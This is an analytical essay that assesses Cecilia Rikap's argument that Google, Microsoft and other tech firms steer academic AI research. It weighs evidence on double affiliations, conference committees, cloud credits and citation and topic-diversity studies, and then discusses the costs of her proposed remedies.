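Rikap says that Google and Microsoft are central to AI research, and she goes further in her slides for *Planning (AI) innovation*, where she speaks of "epistemic totalitarianism", meaning the imposition of topics, methods and ultimately a way of thinking. In an earlier book chapter, *Tech Giants and Artificial Intelligence as a Technological Innovation System*, Rikap and Lundvall (2021) argued more mildly that the companies' dominance gives the field "problematic guidance".

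Her argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Google, Microsoft and a few other companies are central to the network of AI research.
2. A central company can influence even organisations it doesn't work with.
3. The companies have means of doing so, including part-time jobs for professors, seats on conference committees and free cloud computing.
4. Academic research has moved towards the companies' priorities.
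5. The companies therefore steer the field.

The conference network supports the first premise, at least up to 2020. But the conclusion could be false even if all four premises were true, because academics might have changed direction for some other reason. Rikap also needs to show that the companies' jobs, committee seats and computers caused the change.

"Steering" can mean influence, agenda-setting or capture. A company influences academics whenever its work changes theirs, as when a student builds a model with Meta's free PyTorch software. It sets the agenda if its choices determine which problems much of the field considers important. Capture is a stronger claim, that companies' interests decide which questions and methods academics pursue more than academics' own judgement does. If academics take up a Google method because they think it is the best available, Google has set part of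 their agenda without capturing their research.

### Double affiliations

In Rikap's sample of presentations at 14 AI conferences from 2012 to 2020, around 100 universities and public research organisations, most of them in the United States, had scholars who also worked for Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Meta. In her Common Wealth report, she writes that senior academics keep their university's prestige and their students, who bring fresh ideas, while the company pays them very generously for part-time work. She concludes that this arrangement lets the companies "control AI research".

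Slides by Rikap on market concentration list 36 double affiliations for Alphabet, 33 for Microsoft and 13 for Amazon from 2018 to 2020. It is unclear from the slides whether these are people or institutions. The figures fit together most easily if they are institutions. The three numbers add up to 82, but a university with staff at both Google and Microsoft would count twice, so the number of distinct institutions would be somewhat lower. Adding Meta and the six earlier years could bring it to around 100. If the numbers refer to people, the practice was quite rare, with about 80 researchers at the three companies over three years of the field's leading conferences.

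Neither reading shows how much double affiliations matter, because Rikap gives no total for comparison and counts a university with one double-affiliated professor the same as a university with twenty.

The direction of influence is also unclear. Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he joined Google part-time while keeping his ties to the University of Toronto, so in his case the company adopted an academic's agenda. His students might still have chosen problems with Google in mind after he joined, which is the effect that worries Rikap. A researcher could look for it by comparing what professors and their students worked on before and after the professor took a company job, and checking whether similar professors without such jobs also changed direction.

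### Seats on conference committees

According to Rikap's report, Google had nine of the 39 members on the NeurIPS organising committee, and every Big Tech company had at least one. She writes that by joining such committees the companies "get to define what papers will be accepted or win prizes".

That overstates what most organisers can do. At NeurIPS, several reviewers assess each paper without seeing the authors' names. An area chair weighs their reports and recommends a decision, which more senior chairs check. Few of the thousands of people involved are on the organising committee. The committee includes the programme chairs, who run the review process and make the final decisions, but also people who arrange workshops and tutorials and have no say over which papers get in. Rikap's count would be more informative if it separated these roles.

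Programme chairs can also affect the field less directly, since they write the call for papers and choose the senior chairs. Reviewers employed by companies might favour experiments that need a lot of computing power. A count of organisers doesn't measure reviewers' influence, but a count of reviewers and area chairs by employer would come closer.

Rikap calls NeurIPS an extreme case, and her slides support this. Alphabet had 22 committee members across the conferences she studied, with 9 at NeurIPS and 13 across the other 13 conferences. Amazon had 11 members and Microsoft only 7, although Microsoft was far more prominent in the network of joint papers, so a company can evidently become central without many committee seats.

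### Cloud credits for research

Amazon gives some academics free use of its cloud computers. In 2018, the last year for which it published figures, it awarded 387 research credits to 216 organisations. Rikap stresses that these were concentrated, with 49 going to the University of California, 32 to Harvard, and only nine organisations receiving five or more. But California and Harvard together received only about a fifth of the credits, and the other 214 organisations averaged 1.4 each. A typical recipient had one or two projects on Amazon's computers, which is a weak basis for controlling a university's research.

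The credits do have a drawback for academics, who can spend them only on Amazon's cloud and so get used to Amazon's tools. Rikap adds that cloud companies can use credits to identify successful projects and then buy or copy them. Still, a research credit ties its recipient to a supplier more than to a topic, since a biologist could use one to analyse genomes. The credit is more likely to affect the choice of method, because free computing makes computing-intensive methods more attractive. Amazon's records of applications could show whether this happens. If academics who narrowly won a credit later used such methods more than those who narrowly missed one, the credit would be the likely cause.

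Universities also rely on the companies' clouds for their ordinary teaching and research. AlgoSoc (2026), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, reported on a panel at which Rikap and others discussed this dependence as a threat to academic freedom. This dependence could give the companies leverage over every discipline, but it doesn't show whether AI researchers have changed their topics.

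Rikap's 112 interviews for *The Rulers* were at companies, but academics should also know something about whether these firms have captured their research. *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2024) draws on interviews with 90 academics in university AI networks. One spoke of an "enormous amount of money" with "gravitational influence for universities", and said that every university now had an AI institute. This is evidence that money affects what universities set up. Berman and colleagues describe academics both using industry's interests and resisting them, which sounds more like bargaining than totalitarianism.

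### The map of organisations and topics

To support the fourth premise, that academic research has moved towards the companies' priorities, Rikap uses a map of conference papers from 2018 to 2020. The map links organisations to the research topics that come up often in their papers. Rikap connects Tsinghua University with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and Peking University with large language models. She also points out which topics are directly linked to American and Chinese Big Tech.

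Rikap asks whether the pattern reflects a division of labour within China, or whether the two universities are producing frontier AI "with (for) Microsoft". The map can't show which, since it would look the same if Tsinghua had followed Microsoft, if Microsoft had followed Tsinghua, or if both had taken up reinforcement learning because it looked promising.

A map of one period can't show change over time, but Rikap's conference data go back to 2012, so she could map each period separately. Her case would be much stronger if universities that wrote papers with Microsoft took up its topics sooner than similar universities that didn't.

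### Did everyone simply follow what worked?

Academics and companies may have moved in the same direction because the same methods began to work for both. Deep learning, which uses layered neural networks to find patterns in large amounts of data, is the obvious candidate. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that many of its key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s. Researchers could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, when they had enough data and could run the calculations on chips designed for video games.

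The two explanations are partly compatible. Once deep learning worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and computers and so improved it further. Academics could then have good scientific reasons for choosing a method that owed part of its success to company money. I would call that agenda-setting, though many of the academics involved would deny that anyone had captured them.

*Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2023) describes a study by Thilo Hagendorff and Kristof Meding, who searched 10,000 papers from three conferences between 2015 and 2019 for fashionable terms such as "deep", "adversarial" and "reinforcement". Academic papers were about two years behind company papers in using them. This lag is some evidence of capture, since Rikap would expect it if academics follow companies. But it could also appear if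 both groups were responding to the same discoveries, and companies responded faster because they had more computers and specialists.

Better evidence would come from academics who met company researchers for reasons unrelated to their own work. Baruffaldi and Poege (2020), in *A Firm Scientific Community*, used direct flights to study how knowledge passes from scientists to companies at computer science conferences. A direct flight makes a conference easier to attend, and airlines don't choose routes based on academics' research topics. The same method could test Rikap's claim that companies influence academics. If she is right, academics with a direct flight to conferences where Google presented should have turned to Google's topics more often than similar academics without one.

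### Narrower topics

Three independent studies have measured parts of the companies' influence. Their data end between 2020 and 2022, so they describe the field before ChatGPT.

Klinger and colleagues collected AI papers up to August 2020 from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. They used software to sort the words in the abstracts into topics, then measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from each other. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. The rise fits poorly with the simple idea that companies captured the field, because companies were becoming more active in those years while the field was getting broader.

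The comparison between companies and universities fits Rikap's argument better. In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors covered a narrower range of topics on every measure. The difference was less clear when individual organisations were compared. Among 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers, 15 of the 18 estimates suggested that companies' research was narrower, but only five were more than twice their standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

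MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the organisations with the narrowest range of research topics, along with Google and Microsoft. The companies also work most with universities like these. Rikap could take this as a sign that the companies' closest partners have come to resemble them. But a joint paper counts towards both partners' topics, which by itself makes them look more alike, and the estimates for single organisations were very uncertain.

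Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendations and faster processing, while academics did relatively more on medical scans, healthcare, and the law and ethics of AI. Academics therefore still had a distinct agenda in 2020. Rikap cites the study by Klinger and colleagues as showing that company research is "guiding the whole AI community", but the study's evidence does not support so strong a claim. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were more influential, as measured by citations, and called their analysis descriptive.

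### How ideas spread

Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, followed phrases from paper to paper. They analysed about 166,000 AI papers and calculated a "sticking factor" for each phrase and type of author:

sticking factor = papers that cite a group's paper containing the phrase and also use it ÷ all papers that cite a group's paper containing the phrase

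If 200 papers cite Big Tech papers that mention a technique, and 40 of those 200 also mention it, the technique's sticking factor for Big Tech is 0.2.

Giziński and colleagues found that, on average, phrases from academic papers and from Big Tech papers spread about equally well. Because academics also write about many things that companies ignore, they then compared only phrases that appeared in both groups. These spread better from Big Tech papers. This supports Rikap's view that the companies have unusual influence, especially for phrases about data, where the gap was noticeable. It could also mean that readers copy phrases from the papers with the best datasets and software.

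The study gives less support to the idea that the companies decide what AI researchers care about. Medical terms were the largest group among the 251 phrases that spread best, accounting for 70 of them, and Klinger and colleagues found that medicine is one of the areas academics specialise in. Papers written jointly by academics and Big Tech researchers did best in citations. Giziński and colleagues concluded that talk of Big Tech's dominance over AI research is too simple.

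### Who funds the research and who cites it

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, published in December 2025, analyzed the funding that researchers acknowledge in their papers. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences, though not NeurIPS. Despite the title, its "industry" group includes any company that funded research, not only Big Tech.

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Average age of cited work |
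|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 4.79 years |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 4.92 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 5.03 years |

The median company-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the median publicly funded one. The study also reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4 per cent of publicly funded ones. That comparison is less reliable because each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. An h-index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the calculation favours the smaller group.

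Funding type also explains little of the variation in citations. The study gives the share as 13.3 per cent, but this comes from a correlation of 0.133. Squaring the correlation gives the actual share of variance, which is 1.8 per cent.

The findings on insularity count against Rikap's argument. Company-funded papers cited each other about 2 percentage points more than the average for all funding types. But publicly funded and unfunded papers had an even larger excess of citations to their own group, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure. Company-funded papers did cite more recent work, but it was only about seven weeks newer, on average, than the work cited in publicly funded papers.

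Perhaps the most important result for the question of capture is that public and non-profit bodies funded five times as many papers as companies did. Authors sometimes leave funders out of their acknowledgements, and a professor's company salary may not appear there. Even so, most academics with outside funding were not relying on a company for it.

Comparing industry ties across research topics may be a more precise way to look for capture. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) did this in another field and found that 49 per cent of the research had ties to industry. The ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation. Industry funded relatively little work on how the platforms operate, which is more likely to reveal harm that the companies cause. AI researchers could likewise compare topics that help the companies with topics that might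 embarrass them, but they would also need to check whether the money came before or after researchers chose their topics.

### Rikap's remedies and their costs

Rikap wants international rules for the AI labour market. In her slides, she proposes better working conditions in academia, limits on double affiliations, and conference committees without industry members. She also calls for a public research institution to build AI for the common good in the Common Wealth report.

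The main risk in limiting double affiliations is that professors will choose the company. Their universities would then lose them completely, and their students would lose a supervisor and perhaps access to better computers. Rikap's proposal to raise academic salaries would reduce this risk, but governments or universities would have to pay for it, and matching company salaries would be very expensive.

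Keeping industry off committees would deprive conferences of experienced volunteers. Excluding Google's staff alone would have removed nearly a quarter of NeurIPS's organisers. Companies might also put less money and research into the conferences, many of which depend on sponsorship. The benefit is doubtful if most organisers have little say over which papers are accepted. Limiting how many programme chairs or area chairs can come from one company would address Rikap's concern with smaller losses.

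The public institution is her most ambitious proposal. Ideally several countries would run it together, and it would have its own computers, access to public datasets, good salaries and hundreds of experienced researchers. It would be expensive. By Rikap's figures, the British government committed £300 million to a national computing facility for AI research, about half of what Google was spending on each data centre in 2022.

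The institution might also reinforce the trend that worries Klinger and colleagues. Rikap wants it to develop foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many uses. These need the same vast amounts of data and computing power as the companies' own models. The institution could direct its models towards health or the environment and share the results more fairly. But the researchers it hired would also be working on deep learning, leaving fewer people to explore alternatives.
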